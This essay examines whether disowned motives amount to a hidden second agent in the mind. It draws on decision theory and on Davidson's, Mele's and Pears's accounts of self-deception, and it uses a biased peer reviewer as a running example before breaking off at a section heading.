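# Disowned Motives as a Hidden Second Agent: Models of the Divided Mind in Decision Theory

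## What it would mean for a disowned motive to be a second agent

People sometimes act on *disowned motives*, which they sincerely deny or do not recognise. Philosophers discuss such cases as self-deception, psychoanalysts as the work of the unconscious, and some economists as a conflict between several "selves" inside one person. One possible explanation is that the mind contains an unacknowledged second agent with its own aims. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs, can make this idea precise enough to argue about.

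Suppose a researcher called Ana reviews a rival's paper for a journal and gives it 4 out of 10. She would have given it 7 if a stranger had written it. When a colleague asks whether envy affected the score, Ana says no and believes it.

Her sincerity matters because many reviewers mark rivals down deliberately. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) found that competition made reviews less fair. In the experiment, 144 people drew images, submitted them to exhibitions and scored one another's work from 0 to 10. In the competitive version, the artists whose images went on display had to share the reward. Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, describes reviewers who knew they were competing with an artist for the same exhibition and marked the image down on purpose, so no hidden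 motive is needed to explain their scores.

### Four readings of a low score

A steady gap of three points against rivals over fifty reviews more or less rules out the explanation that Ana simply made mistakes, perhaps because she misread a proof or read a paper late at night. Such mistakes should have nothing to do with who wrote the paper, so they should affect friends, strangers and rivals alike.

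Or Ana has a bias that she does not notice. Philosophers call this explanation "deflationary": a desire distorts how a person handles evidence, though she never intends to deceive herself and need not know the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out the most developed version, by the philosopher Alfred Mele. His account includes no second agent. Ana deceives herself if her belief is false, her motives biased how she treated the evidence, this treatment caused the belief, and the evidence she had pointed the other way. Mele later added that she consciously sees a significant chance that she is wrong, and that she mistakes her own reasoning for sound critical reflection.

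On another reading, Ana wants her rival to fail and acts on that desire, but has a false belief about what she wants. She is then one agent, with one set of aims and one stock of information, who reports her own mind inaccurately. The encyclopedia gives the example of Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results and ignores an email from her teacher about her performance. Some philosophers would say that Ellen believes her grades are bad but wrongly believes that she believes they are good.

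Finally, something in Ana's mind may be an agent. A *part* is a component of a mind that a model represents as having its own preferences, and sometimes its own beliefs. The *whole* is Ana, whose single stream of actions results from what her parts do. Philosophers who divide the mind disagree about how much independence a part needs. Amélie Rorty's deceiving part is a fairly autonomous agent with beliefs, desires and intentions, while Donald Davidson requires only a boundary between conflicting attitudes. Only a part close to Rorty's description would be a *hidden second agent* in the full sense.

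### Three marks of a second agent

A second agent, unlike a motive that merely pushes a person in one direction, has its own aims, its own information, and flexible means of pursuing those aims.

Having an aim takes more than serving a function. A moth's wings deceive birds although the moth plans nothing, and a harsh reading of a rival's paper might protect Ana's self-esteem just as automatically. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* bases its account on function for a related reason, to avoid concluding either that people plan to deceive themselves or that they do it by accident. If a part of Ana aims to hold her rival back, her low scores should appear when a good review would help the rival and fade when the review would make no difference to the rival's prospects, even if the rival's name annoys her as much as ever.

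The part must have information that Ana cannot use for her other purposes. Suppose the journal hides authors' names, but the rival's papers contain small clues, such as a favourite turn of phrase. Ana is offered a cash prize for guessing who wrote each paper. If she guesses no better than chance, yet always gives the rival's papers lower scores, then something in her is using a clue that she cannot use to guess the author. Even this would not prove that the part is an agent, since a familiar phrase could sour her mood without one.

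A case described by Rorty lacks this mark. Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, believes that she does not have cancer, yet draws up a detailed will and writes unusually effusive letters. Mele replies that she need only think there is a significant chance that she has cancer, which an undivided mind can think, so her behaviour doesn't require a part of her that knows.

Flexible means are the easiest mark of a second agent to test. *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), on strategic behaviour among reviewers, compares scoring papers with ranking them. Suppose that Ana has a paper of her own in the same contest. If reviewers give scores and the organisers average them, her best tactic is to give every paper the lowest score. If reviewers have to rank the papers, no fixed tactic is always best, because pushing one paper down lifts another. She has to consider how her own work compares with the papers in front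 of her. If the contest switched from scores to rankings, a hidden strategist would change tactics, whereas a fixed bias would stay the same.

Suppose the editor promises to compare Ana's scores with those of two other reviewers, which would expose her bias. A hidden strategist should then stop marking the rival down, or do the damage somewhere the editor does not look, such as by sending the report late. Publicity can change how people review. *The peer review game* describes an online experiment in which authors and reviewers cooperated more once reviewers' behaviour became public, but publicity there also made it possible to reward reviewers, so the risk of exposure may not explain the whole change.

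But a bias can also respond to consequences. On Mele's view, how much evidence a person demands before accepting a belief depends on how much an error in either direction would harm her. The encyclopedia's example is Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and needs a great deal of evidence to accept that exploited farmers produce it, because he does not want this to be true. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, where he would lose his credibility by being wrong, he would be more sensitive to the same evidence. The editor's promise affects Ana similarly. Wrongly calling a good paper weak now has consequences for her, so she reads more carefully and the gap shrinks, without any second agent. A bias that stops under scrutiny is therefore evidence against a *rigid* bias, but against little else. Damage that moves elsewhere is stronger evidence for a second agent, but one agent with an unacknowledged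 desire could cause that too. The best evidence would be tactics that adapt by using information Ana cannot access.

Real people do show some of this flexibility. Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, ran six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants whose decisions reflected a candidate's gender or race justified them by overstating the importance of whatever qualifications their favourite had. They appeared unbiased to other people and to themselves. Ana could hide her motive in the same way, by prizing rigour when her rival's paper is original but loose, and originality when it is rigorous but dull. This requires no information that Ana lacks, so an unacknowledged desire or a fairly flexible bias would explain it as well as a second agent would.

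### Open temptation and hidden motives

A dieter who eats a slice of cake usually knows that she wants the cake and that she wants to lose weight. If she eats it while judging that she shouldn't, she shows what philosophers call *akrasia*, which is acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. Ana, by contrast, judges that the paper deserves a 4 and acts on that judgement. The dieter can name both of her motives, while Ana will talk about the paper's sample size. A two-self model may describe the dieter very well without giving any reason to believe in a hidden agent, because she hides nothing from herself.

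The oldest well-known argument for dividing the mind concerns open conflict. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a thirsty person who wants to drink and, on reflection, also wants not to. He holds that one thing cannot take opposite attitudes to the same object in the same respect at the same time, and he ends with three parts: reason, spirit and appetite (*Ancient Theories of Soul*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Agency in Plato's Republic* argues that appetite can even reason from ends to means, which makes it look somewhat like an agent. Freud focused on concealed motives instead. In *A Note on the Unconscious in Psycho-Analysis* (1912), he described people who carry out an order given under hypnosis but do not remember receiving it. In 1915, he advised judging one's own unexplained acts "as if they belonged to someone else" (quoted in LacanOnline's *Reading ‘The Unconscious’*,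 2010). He did not mean this literally, since he had already dismissed a second, split-off consciousness as a "gratuitous assumption" in the 1912 paper. Davidson later defended a version of Freud's divided mind.

Freud also distinguished a state that is merely unconscious, as most memories are at any given moment, from one that some force keeps out of consciousness. Wakefield (2018), in *“Unconscious” as “Mental and Not Conscious”*, argues that Freud had a case for unconscious mental states that did not depend on repression at all. *Suppression* means keeping a thought or motive from awareness or from action, and *repression* is its supposed unconscious form. If Ana has merely failed to notice her envy, a blunt question from a friend might bring it to light. If a second agent has an interest in staying hidden, the question should meet resistance: irritation, or a change of subject. (Ordinary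 embarrassment produces the same behaviour, unfortunately.)

### Preferences, utility and aggregation

To *prefer* one option to another is, roughly, to be disposed to choose it when both are available. Ana prefers accepting a paper to rejecting it if she would tick "accept" on a form with only those two boxes. Her preferences are *transitive* if they carry over along a chain. For example, if she prefers accepting to asking for revisions, and asking for revisions to rejecting, she also prefers accepting to rejecting. A person whose preferences run in a circle may pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with, but less money. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

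Preferences are *complete* if, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. People's preferences are often not complete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences points out that in everyday life they often do not need to be. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may be unable to rank them. If she found the two exactly equal, an extra £500 a year as a lawyer would make her prefer law. If she still cannot rank them with the extra money, her preferences are *incomplete*.

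A *utility function* assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. Jason Collins, in notes on behavioural economics, gives a banana 3, an orange 2 and an apple 1, then points out that 300, 2 and 1 would describe the same preferences, since only the order matters. When choices involve chance, the sizes of the gaps matter too. An even gamble between the banana and the apple has an expected utility of 2 on the first scale, the same as the orange, but 150.5 on the second, where the orange is still 2. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University state the basic theorem for choices without chance, which is that a utility function over a finite set of options exists exactly when preferences are complete, transitive and reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself).

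If Ana has two parts, something must turn their preferences into one review. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that does so. Suppose that a fair part and an envious part assign the utilities below, and that the rule is a weighted sum. (This assumes that a point means the same on both scales, which is a large assumption.)

| Verdict | Fair part | Envious part | Equal weights | 70% fair, 30% envious | 30% fair, 70% envious |
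|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | **2.1** | 0.9 |
| Revise | 2 | 2 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reject | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | **2.1** |

With equal weights, Ana asks for revisions, and shifting the weights either way makes her accept or reject. If instead both parts had to consent to any change from a starting verdict, that verdict would always stand, because the two parts rank the verdicts in opposite orders.

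### Fit, prediction and existence

Changing one weight in a two-agent model can produce any of the three verdicts, so the model can easily fit what Ana does, and that fit is only weak evidence for the model.

It is harder to tell whether the model *predicts* better than a one-agent model. Someone would have to set the weights using Ana's past reviews, forecast her next ones, perhaps under a new scoring system, and show that the forecasts are more accurate than a one-agent model's. They cannot be more accurate if the weights and utilities stay fixed and both parts share the same information, because the weighted sum is itself a utility function, and a single agent with that function would make the same choices as the two parts together. The two-agent model can predict better only where it departs from this arrangement, for instance because the parts act on different information.

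A two-agent model can predict a person's behavior well without showing that the person contains two agents. Physicists can predict the path of a ray of light by treating it as if it chose the quickest route, but this doesn't show that light has preferences. The same doubt applies to models of one agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences reports a continuing dispute over whether preferences, as economists use the term, are mental states or a separate theoretical concept, and Collins remarks that the mind does not actually work by calculating utilities. Even if a mind has parts, those parts may not be agents. Kaj Sotala, writing about "subagents" on the Alignment Forum, allows that they may be passive sets of beliefs that a single system uses one at a time. A person with a mind like that could truthfully say "part of me wants this" and still be only one agent. Showing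 that Ana is two agents would require evidence about how her mind stores the envious aim and the information that serves it, and about what keeps both apart from the rest of her.

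## Philosophical arguments for and against dividing the mind

In "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982; reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), Donald Davidson argued that minds have divisions. His argument starts from the way people explain one another's behaviour, and he thought it needed no evidence about how minds store aims or information. It supports a weaker kind of division than some of its critics have attacked.

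### From irrationality to a divided mind

Explaining an action by a reason means citing a desire and a belief. Davidson requires that the two make the action look sensible from the person's own point of view and that they cause it. He borrows an example from Freud. A man walking in a park stumbles on a branch, thinks it may endanger other people and throws it into a hedge. On the way home he realises that it may stick out of the hedge and still be a danger, so he gets off his tram, returns to the park and puts the branch back where he found it. Although the man is fussy, he has a reason for each of these actions.

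Davidson then changes the story. The man weighs the danger against the time and trouble, concludes that he should stay on the tram, and goes back anyway, which is akrasia. He still has a reason to go back, since somebody might trip. But he also accepts what Davidson calls the principle of continence, that one should do what one judges best, everything considered. Davidson thinks any creature that can deliberate must accept this principle. The man already considered his worry about the branch when he deliberated, and other considerations outweighed it. The worry then causes him to override the principle as well, without being a reason to override it.

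Wishful thinking is a simpler case. A young man wishes he had shapely calves, and the wish makes him believe that he has them. The belief gives him pleasure, which is a reason to want it, but the pleasure is not evidence that his calves are shapely.

Davidson finds it hard to explain how a mental cause can fail to be a reason for its effect. If one describes the cause as a blind physical force, the effect is no longer irrational, just something that happened to the person, like a sneeze. If one describes it as a desire or a belief, ordinary psychological explanation requires it to be a reason for what it caused, and it isn't one.

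Between two people, however, it is common and unpuzzling for one person's mental state to cause another's without being a reason for it. Suppose Davidson wants a neighbour to come into his garden, so he grows a beautiful flower there. The neighbour longs to look at it and walks in. Davidson's desire caused the neighbour's longing but was not a reason for it, and the neighbour may never have known about it. Davidson proposes that a single mind can work in the same way if it contains partly independent structures. Each structure is a web of beliefs, desires and expectations that support one another, and is more consistent than the person as a whole. Mental states within a web give reasons for one another, but a state in one web can also cause a state in another without being a reason for it.

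### How little Davidson claims

These structures overlap. Two contradictory beliefs about whether one will pass a test both depend on the same large body of knowledge about tests, so they cannot belong to wholly separate minds. Davidson draws the boundary between structures wherever one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. This boundary need not be permanent, and nobody finds it by introspection.

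Davidson does not think that a part of the mind must be a little agent. In "Who is Fooled?" (1997), he rejects the idea of two minds acting independently and instead describes "a single mind not wholly integrated".

The akratic person may also be fully aware of his own irrationality and the motives behind it. The man in the park can see both that his trip is absurd and why he is making it. Davidson is willing to posit unconscious states where they would explain behaviour that a person's own account does not, but he doesn't use them in his argument for dividing the mind.

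He also rejects what he calls the Medea Principle, after the mother in Greek tragedy who begs her own hand not to kill her children. The principle holds that people act against their better judgement only when an alien force overwhelms their will. Davidson objects that the act would then not be intentional, and the person would be responsible only for resisting too weakly. A hidden agent that overpowered Ana would raise the same problem, because the low score would no longer be something she did.

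Davidson's account makes it easy for a mind to count as divided. He points out that a person may recall a name by humming a tune, though the tune is no reason for the name. Someone who sets out to become less jealous also changes a desire for reasons outside it. If every such break between cause and reason marks a boundary, healthy people have many boundaries, and very few of them could have an agent on the other side. A part in Davidson's sense has coherent desires and beliefs, but it doesn't need information that the rest of the person lacks, or tactics for getting its way.

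### The two paradoxes of self-deception

Self-deception seems to require a stronger division of the mind, because deception normally involves a deceiver and a victim. Mele's *Real Self-Deception* (1998) attributes this apparent need to the assumptions that a deceiver must believe the truth and that deceiving is always intentional.

The assumption about belief produces the *static* paradox, which concerns a person's state of mind at one moment. If Ana deceives herself as a swindler deceives a customer, then as deceiver she believes the paper deserves a 7, and as victim she believes it deserves a 4. The assumption about intention produces the *dynamic* paradox, which concerns how she gets into that state. She has to carry out a plan to mislead herself, but the plan should fail because she knows about it.

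Davidson answers the static paradox by noting that a man can believe that he is bald, and also believe that he is not bald, without believing the single proposition "I am bald and not bald", as long as he does not put the two beliefs together. Davidson's longer example is Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and has good reason to expect to fail again. The thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on the fact that he knows the examiner, until he believes that he will pass. The boundary in Carlos's mind shuts out the rule that one should believe what all one's evidence supports. On Davidson's account, Carlos must stay aware that the evidence points to failure, because this awareness keeps him working at the happier belief.

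A lapse of time can separate deceiver from victim as well as a division in the mind can. Mele imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster, who falsely writes in his own diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Weeks later, having forgotten the trick, he reads the entry and believes it. Ike deceives himself intentionally and without paradox, but few cases of self-deception are like his. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a philosopher who persuades herself that her article is very good while she is still reading the accurate criticisms in the rejection letter.

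David Pears put a more capable deceiver inside the mind. *The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) illustrates his theory with the example of Agnes, whose husband Ralph comes home late smelling of cheap perfume. Her friends have seen him dining with another woman. Agnes insists that he is faithful, defends him too loudly and avoids places where she might run into him. In Pears's theory, her main system contains whatever is accessible to her consciousness, and a sub-system contains whatever else is needed to explain what she says and does. The sub-system forms around her wish that Ralph be faithful. It holds a "cautionary belief" that this wish, not the evidence, sustains her trust in him, and it hides that belief from the main system. It need not believe that Ralph is unfaithful. When new evidence makes Agnes doubt him, the sub-system has to hide the cautionary belief again, much as a swindler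 wins back a suspicious victim.

Unlike Davidson's structures, this sub-system has all three marks of a second agent: an aim, flexible means of pursuing it, and information that it withholds from the rest of Agnes. Rorty's deceiving part is even more like a person. Such theories remove the static paradox by placing the conflicting states in different systems, and they deal with the dynamic paradox by hiding the plan from its victim. But Griffioen objects that if "Agnes" refers to the conscious system, the intention to deceive belongs to something else, and it is no longer clear that Agnes has deceived *herself*.

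Davidson disagrees with Pears for a different reason. Pears's self-deceiver succeeds by losing sight of how she came to her belief, which leaves her in a comfortable and consistent frame of mind. Davidson thinks reality keeps threatening beliefs like Carlos's, so self-deception can be a continuing conflict as well as a process that ends in peace.

### Objections to a deceiver inside the mind

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre attacked Freud's version of the inner deceiver, a censor that keeps unwelcome wishes out of consciousness. Sartre argued that the censor would have to recognise a forbidden wish to stop it, and tell it apart from the harmless wishes it lets through. When a patient resists an analyst's questions, the censor must also recognise that the questions are getting close to the truth. So the censor knows what it hides, even though its whole purpose is not to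 know it. Sartre concluded that Freud had moved self-deception into the censor without explaining it. The philosopher Marcia Cavell, whom Griffioen quotes, argues similarly that if what represses and what is repressed are both unconscious, deceiver and deceived are together again in the unconscious.

This is a serious problem for a censor that must also keep the secret from itself. A sub-system like Agnes's avoids the problem because it can know exactly what it is hiding, as long as the main system does not. But then the theory describes one agent lying to another. Sartre also assumes that people must know what they are avoiding in order to avoid it selectively. This is doubtful, because people often avoid a subject when it begins to feel unpleasant, before they know why.

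Davidson reports that Sartre also worried about responsibility. If acts and intentions belong to parts of people, it is hard to see why anyone should blame the whole person for them. Mark Johnston made a related objection in 1988, writing that Davidson's approach, taken literally, "implausibly represents the self-deceiver as a victim of something like multiple-personality". The objection is weak against Davidson's own theory, given how much he disclaims, but much stronger against Rorty's and Pears's. Pears himself recognized its force. He compared the idea of a man within to a harpooner in *Moby-Dick* who is shut below deck until his moment comes, and called it a drastic hypothesis. Mele adds that cases of multiple personality, if they are genuine, may be closer to one person deceiving another than to self-deception.

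Johnston's remark appears in an entry on self-deception by Van Leeuwen (2013) in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, which also lists what a deceiving part would have to be able to do. It needs the goal of deceiving. It must believe the opposite of what it conveys, or it would be making an honest mistake. It has to pass information to the main system, and it has to know what the main system already knows. In Ana's case, the part would want her to think herself fair, would believe that the paper deserves more than a 4, would supply her with usable criticisms, and would keep track of what she has noticed about her own reviewing. (Van Leeuwen takes Davidson to hold that one part really does deceive another, which is not what Davidson says.)

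The four abilities on this list are compatible, since a person who lies to a colleague has all of them. But a theorist has to credit Ana with a second set, and a low score is very little evidence for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites disputed research on the flexible, unconscious pursuit of goals. If that research held up, a part of the mind with these abilities would be less unusual.

John Heil asks whether irrationality requires a divided mind. In "Minds Divided" (1989), he describes someone who insults Wayne against his better judgement. The desire to insult Wayne, Heil writes, "enjoys motivational clout disproportionate to my assessment of it". A person with an undivided mind can rank a desire low, still feel it strongly, and sometimes act on it. Heil also finds Davidson's theory needlessly complicated.

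Amen, in *Davidson on Irrationality and Division*, replies that Heil has described akrasia without explaining what is irrational about it. In Davidson's theory, a judgement about what is best is conditional on the reasons behind it, while an intention is an unconditional judgement that the act is desirable, so the two do not contradict each other. The intention does contradict the principle of continence. An undivided mind that kept both in view would be accepting an open contradiction, which Davidson thinks nobody can do.

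Amen's reply works only for someone who already accepts that an intention is a kind of judgement. Anyone who thinks that strong desires can produce intentions directly may accept Heil's account and see nothing left to explain. The example of the flower in the garden shows that having two minds is enough to let a mental cause operate without being a reason, but something less than a division might be enough too. Davidson has a coherent way to describe irrationality, but he hasn't shown that it is the only one.

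### Mele's account without a deceiver

Mele rejects both assumptions behind the paradoxes. In one ordinary sense, to deceive people is just to cause them to believe something false. Mele once told his son that some keys were on the desk, believing it himself, but they weren't. He deceived his son in this sense without intending to and without knowing the truth. If self-deception is like this, Ana can deceive herself without a hidden belief in the 7 or a plan.

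She does need a bias, and Mele describes several ways a desire can produce one. Some errors of thinking occur without any motive. For example, people remember vivid information more easily, and when they test a hypothesis they tend to notice whatever confirms it. A desire can cause these errors by making some facts more vivid than others, or by suggesting which hypothesis to test. In an experiment by Ziva Kunda that Mele cites, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to breast disease. They may have read it more critically, or less carefully, and neither requires an intention to protect a belief.

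One of Mele's examples is almost Ana's case from the other side. A journal rejects Don's paper. He hopes that the decision was a mistake, reads the referees' comments and decides that they misunderstood a crucial, complex point. A few weeks later he rereads everything in a calmer mood and sees that they were right. He did not start out believing that the rejection was fair and then try to change his mind.

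People can deceive themselves through deliberate acts without intending to be deceived. Mele describes Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She chooses to linger over photographs of the two of them playing, because they comfort her, and turns away from memories of the times he left her behind to play ball with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that he loved her more than anyone else.

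Mele also separates having a motive from knowing that one is acting on it. He imagines a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love, but who believes that she simply wants to be a lawyer. Her wish can guide her without her believing, "at any level", that it does. On this view, Ana may have given a 4 for a reason that no part of her knows, whereas theorists of the hidden agent tend to assume that if she doesn't know the reason, some part of her must.

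The account is weakest where people avoid the truth with great precision, as Agnes does. Critics such as Robert Audi say that this shows real knowledge of the unwelcome fact. Mele replies, as he did about Dr Androvna, that a suspicion would be enough, and for Agnes it probably is. Someone who dodged evidence she could not consciously have anticipated would be harder to explain.

### Why bias strikes only sometimes

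People want many things to be true but deceive themselves about only some of them. José Luis Bermúdez calls this the selectivity problem, and he and William Talbott think it supports the view that self-deception is intentional. While Don was revising his paper, he may have wanted it to be ready just as much as he later wanted the rejection to be wrong, and his evidence may have been equally mixed. Yet he kept working on it for another week. On Talbott's view, Don decided, without being aware of it, to deceive himself about the rejection but not about whether the paper was ready.

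Mele replies that something must explain why Don formed that intention only once, and whatever explains it may explain the bias directly. Perhaps Don strongly wanted to avoid submitting an unfinished paper, but later cared much less about whether he was being unjust to the referees.

Josh was so hard to convince about his chocolate because of these error costs. They can also lead people who hope for the same thing to need different amounts of evidence before they believe it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* quotes Mele's example of a CIA officer accused of treason. His parents need less evidence of his innocence than his staff do, because the staff would be in danger if they wrongly trusted him.

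Elementary decision theory makes the idea exact. Let *a* be the loss from accepting a false claim and *r* the loss from rejecting a true one. If the claim has probability *p*, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*a* for accepting it and *pr* for rejecting it. Accepting therefore has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *r*). Suppose that Ana, after reading a paper, thinks it is 70% likely to be good. With invented values for *a* and *r*, she would judge it as follows.

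| Whose paper | Cost of wrongly thinking it good (*a*) | Cost of wrongly thinking it weak (*r*) | Probability she requires | Her verdict at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | 1 | 1 | 50% | Good |
| Her rival's | 4 | 1 | 80% | Weak |
| Her rival's, with the editor comparing scores | 4 | 4 | 50% | Good |

A single agent reaches all three verdicts from the same information. Ana does not need to do any arithmetic, as long as her sense of what would hurt affects how hard she is to convince.

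Bermúdez objects that people whose motives lead them to require less evidence for a belief still don't always end up believing it. He is right, but no one has a complete theory of how beliefs form, and the rival view has the same gap. Its defenders must explain why people intend to deceive themselves on some occasions and not others, and why they sometimes fail. This selectivity therefore gives little support to the idea of a second agent.

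### Ana under both accounts

How Davidson's account applies to Ana depends on what she noticed while reading the paper. If she recognised that its strengths outweighed its faults, and envy then led her to concentrate on the sample size until she believed the 4 was right, she is like Carlos. A boundary separates that belief from her recognition of the paper's strengths, which could still undermine it. Nearly everything else, including her knowledge of the field and her idea of a good experiment, lies on both sides. The envy is hers, and no second agent in her mind is working against the rival. If she never recognised how good the paper was, she falls outside Davidson's account of self-deception, although envy may still have caused her belief without being a reason for it.

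Mele's account explains Ana's behaviour either way. Envy makes the faults vivid, so she checks the proofs twice and reads the discussion once. His example of Don suggests that if the rival moved to another field and Ana reread the paper a year later, she should see that it deserved a 7. A sub-system of Pears's kind might let her see this too, since it would have nothing left to protect. While the envy lasts, a protective sub-system should answer a friend's questions with one new justification after another. But a merely stubborn person would do the same, so only justifications that drew on something Ana did not know would favour Pears. Without such evidence, Mele's explanation is better because it uses only processes that everyone already accepts.

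### Concealed rationality

Near the end of the 1982 essay, Davidson argues that no theory of irrationality can entirely escape a difficulty. If we explain irrationality too well, "we turn it into a concealed form of rationality". If we attribute too much to incoherence, we lose the background of sensible beliefs and desires we need to identify anyone's attitudes, including the irrational ones.

The first danger arises if the second agent is fully rational. Suppose that something in Ana wants her rival to fail, recognises his style and picks the most damaging score that she can defend. Giving a 4 is then an intelligent move. Ana's own belief is also reasonable, because she is judging by the criticisms that reached her, so the second agent deceives her without either of them being irrational.

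Davidson can't object to parts of the mind merely for being rational, since the parts in his own theory are more consistent than the whole. In his theory, the person is still irrational because the parts largely overlap and belong to her, so she has what she needs to reach the right verdict but fails to combine it. This description fits less well as the hidden agent becomes more independent. Ana is no more irrational for failing to use a separate agent's knowledge than for failing to use her neighbour's.

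So the warning counts heavily against using a fully rational second agent to explain irrationality, but it doesn't show that no such agent exists. Some conduct that looks irrational may be rational in a hidden way. Freud thought this about slips of the tongue and convenient forgetting, and models with a rational unconscious build on the same idea. But almost any foolish act would serve some purpose, so inventing a hidden agent to fit Ana's scores is as easy as adjusting the weights in a two-part model, and neither fit is much evidence that the model is true.

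## Models that give the hidden motive its own aims and information

A hidden agent could explain more about Ana's scores if someone specified in advance what it wants, what it knows and what it controls. Two bloggers and several economists have tried this, and their models differ on all three.

### An unconscious part that cannot act

Wei Dai, a programmer who also writes about decision theory, described a toy agent with two parts in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009). The "master", which stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind, wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave", which stands for the conscious parts, wants pleasure, the absence of pain, and whatever else the master has made it want.

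Only the conscious part can act or speak. The unconscious part influences it through pleasure and pain, and by changing its *terminal values*, the things it wants for their own sake. It might make a mathematician's conscious part obsessed with number theory, as a way of gaining status. Years later she might suddenly decide that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and go into politics and philanthropy. She notices that her interests have changed, but doesn't know that the unconscious part changed them to gain more status and power.

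This agent can honestly say that she loves mathematics for its own sake, because the part of her that speaks doesn't know that another part is seeking status. She can also seek power for sincerely altruistic reasons and then lose her altruism once the power is secure. Dai thinks the model explains why people want pleasure but don't want a wire in the brain that supplies it constantly. A person with such a wire would have little chance of sex, status or power, so the unconscious part gives people an aversion to it that they can't fully explain.

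Dai says that the model ignores akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, and the model's structure rules it out. When the unconscious part wants something done, it changes what the conscious part values, and the conscious part then does what it judges best by its new values. A dieter in this model would eat the cake without guilt, because she would have stopped caring about her weight or decided that the pleasure was worth it.

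The model doesn't fit Ana very well. Her unconscious part wants status, which her rival threatens, but it can't write the 4 itself. If it gave her a passion for large samples, she would also mark strangers down for small ones. Making the rival's papers unpleasant to read would at least single out the rival's work. The economist Robin Hanson, whose writings on hidden motives inspired the model, suggested in a comment on the post that a better repair would be to let the unconscious part interfere with beliefs as well as values. It could then make Ana think this particular paper is weak.

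Other readers doubted that anything in the mind has this much control. One wrote that torture wouldn't hurt if the unconscious part could withhold pain whenever pain didn't serve its purposes. Mathematics is also a poor route to status for most people who pursue it, so a planner who wanted status would rarely choose it. Another reader suggested that evolution shaped people's pleasures and enthusiasms long ago and that nothing directs them now. On that view, an obsession with model trains is an evolved tendency misfiring. This explains the variety of human interests at least as well as Dai's model does.

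### Whose preferences count

Dai built the model as a test for anyone trying to work out what a person really wants and state it in a consistent form. If the person has two parts with different aims, they must decide whose preferences to include.

One possibility is to treat the agent as a single individual whose real values are those of the unconscious part. The conscious part's values are then only means to them, much like the small tasks that a mind assigns to its routines, which nobody counts among the person's deepest wishes. On this view, Ana really did want to give a 4, and she holds her ideal of fairness because it helps her succeed.

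Another possibility is to count only the conscious part. Perhaps only conscious beings matter morally, and the conscious part is also in charge from day to day. It might escape the unconscious part's control, for instance by building an AI with altruistic goals before the unconscious part could remove the conscious part's altruism. The blogger Scott Alexander had already sided with the conscious part in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009), arguing that only it is potentially rational and guided by morality. Dai objects that its values are unstable, so the answer would depend on when someone asked. A commenter replied that people often fall in love partly by chance and don't love the person any less for that.

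The remaining possibility is a compromise between the two parts. Dai attributed this view to Hanson but didn't claim to understand the reasons for it. Hanson has said that he doesn't think the unconscious is right and the conscious wrong, and that he wants the conflicting parts of a person to make peace. Both parts would gain from a compromise. The mathematician wastes years of training when her interests suddenly change, and she would waste fewer if her conscious interests had been closer to what the unconscious part was after. But Hanson also thinks that a gap between what people sincerely profess and what they are really after helps them win allies, so a person who became more honest by closing the gap might lose a lot.

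Dai accepted that the parts have reason to get along from day to day, but asked whether the conscious part would still owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely. Hanson answered that neither part of a human mind is built to work without the other, so a takeover would require a complete redesign. This is a good practical argument for compromise, but it doesn't show that the unconscious part's wishes deserve any weight in themselves, which was Dai's question.

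### A conscious part that handles public relations

Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, extended Dai's model to include akrasia. In his version, the unconscious part controls most actions and presents them to the conscious part as the conscious part's own. The conscious part works like a public relations agency. People gain friends by professing love, compassion and honour, but most people lie badly. So the unconscious part, which wants sex, status and survival, sets up a conscious part that sincerely believes in these noble aims and lets it speak to others.

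If the noble aims never affected behaviour, other people would notice that the person's actions had no connection to her words, and stop trusting her. The conscious part would notice too, and after repeatedly breaking promises of eternal love, it could no longer make the next one sincerely. The unconscious part therefore has to give up some of what it wants and allow some good behaviour, partly to convince others and partly to convince the conscious part, which Alexander calls self-signalling.

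Alexander's example is a man who wants to impress a woman by giving money to save the rainforest. Whether he gives depends on how much he wants her, how far the gift would convince her that he cares, and what it costs him. With invented figures, if winning her is worth $2,000 to him and a gift would raise his chances by 5 percentage points, the gift is worth making if it costs no more than $100. If it costs more, the unconscious part refuses, and he does not do what he sincerely thinks he should. This is akrasia, although Alexander thinks that some akrasia has nothing to do with signalling.

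Alexander once crossed a street to avoid a beggar. This puzzled him, because he could have given the man money or refused. In the model, refusing would damage his conscious belief that he is compassionate, and giving would cost money. Crossing the street avoids both, as long as he doesn't think about why he is doing it. Once he did think about it, he expected to stop. So the unconscious part benefits if the conscious part reasons badly about certain subjects. For example, someone who worked out that her love of the environment required her to cycle to work would have to cycle or admit that she cared less than she thought.

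This unconscious part has all three marks of a second agent. It has selfish aims, it knows why the person crossed the street, and it can carry out elaborate plots to deceive the conscious part. The same model would also fit Ana's case. She would believe in fair reviewing, review strangers fairly, and mark down her rival only where she could find a respectable reason.

### Too convenient and too clever

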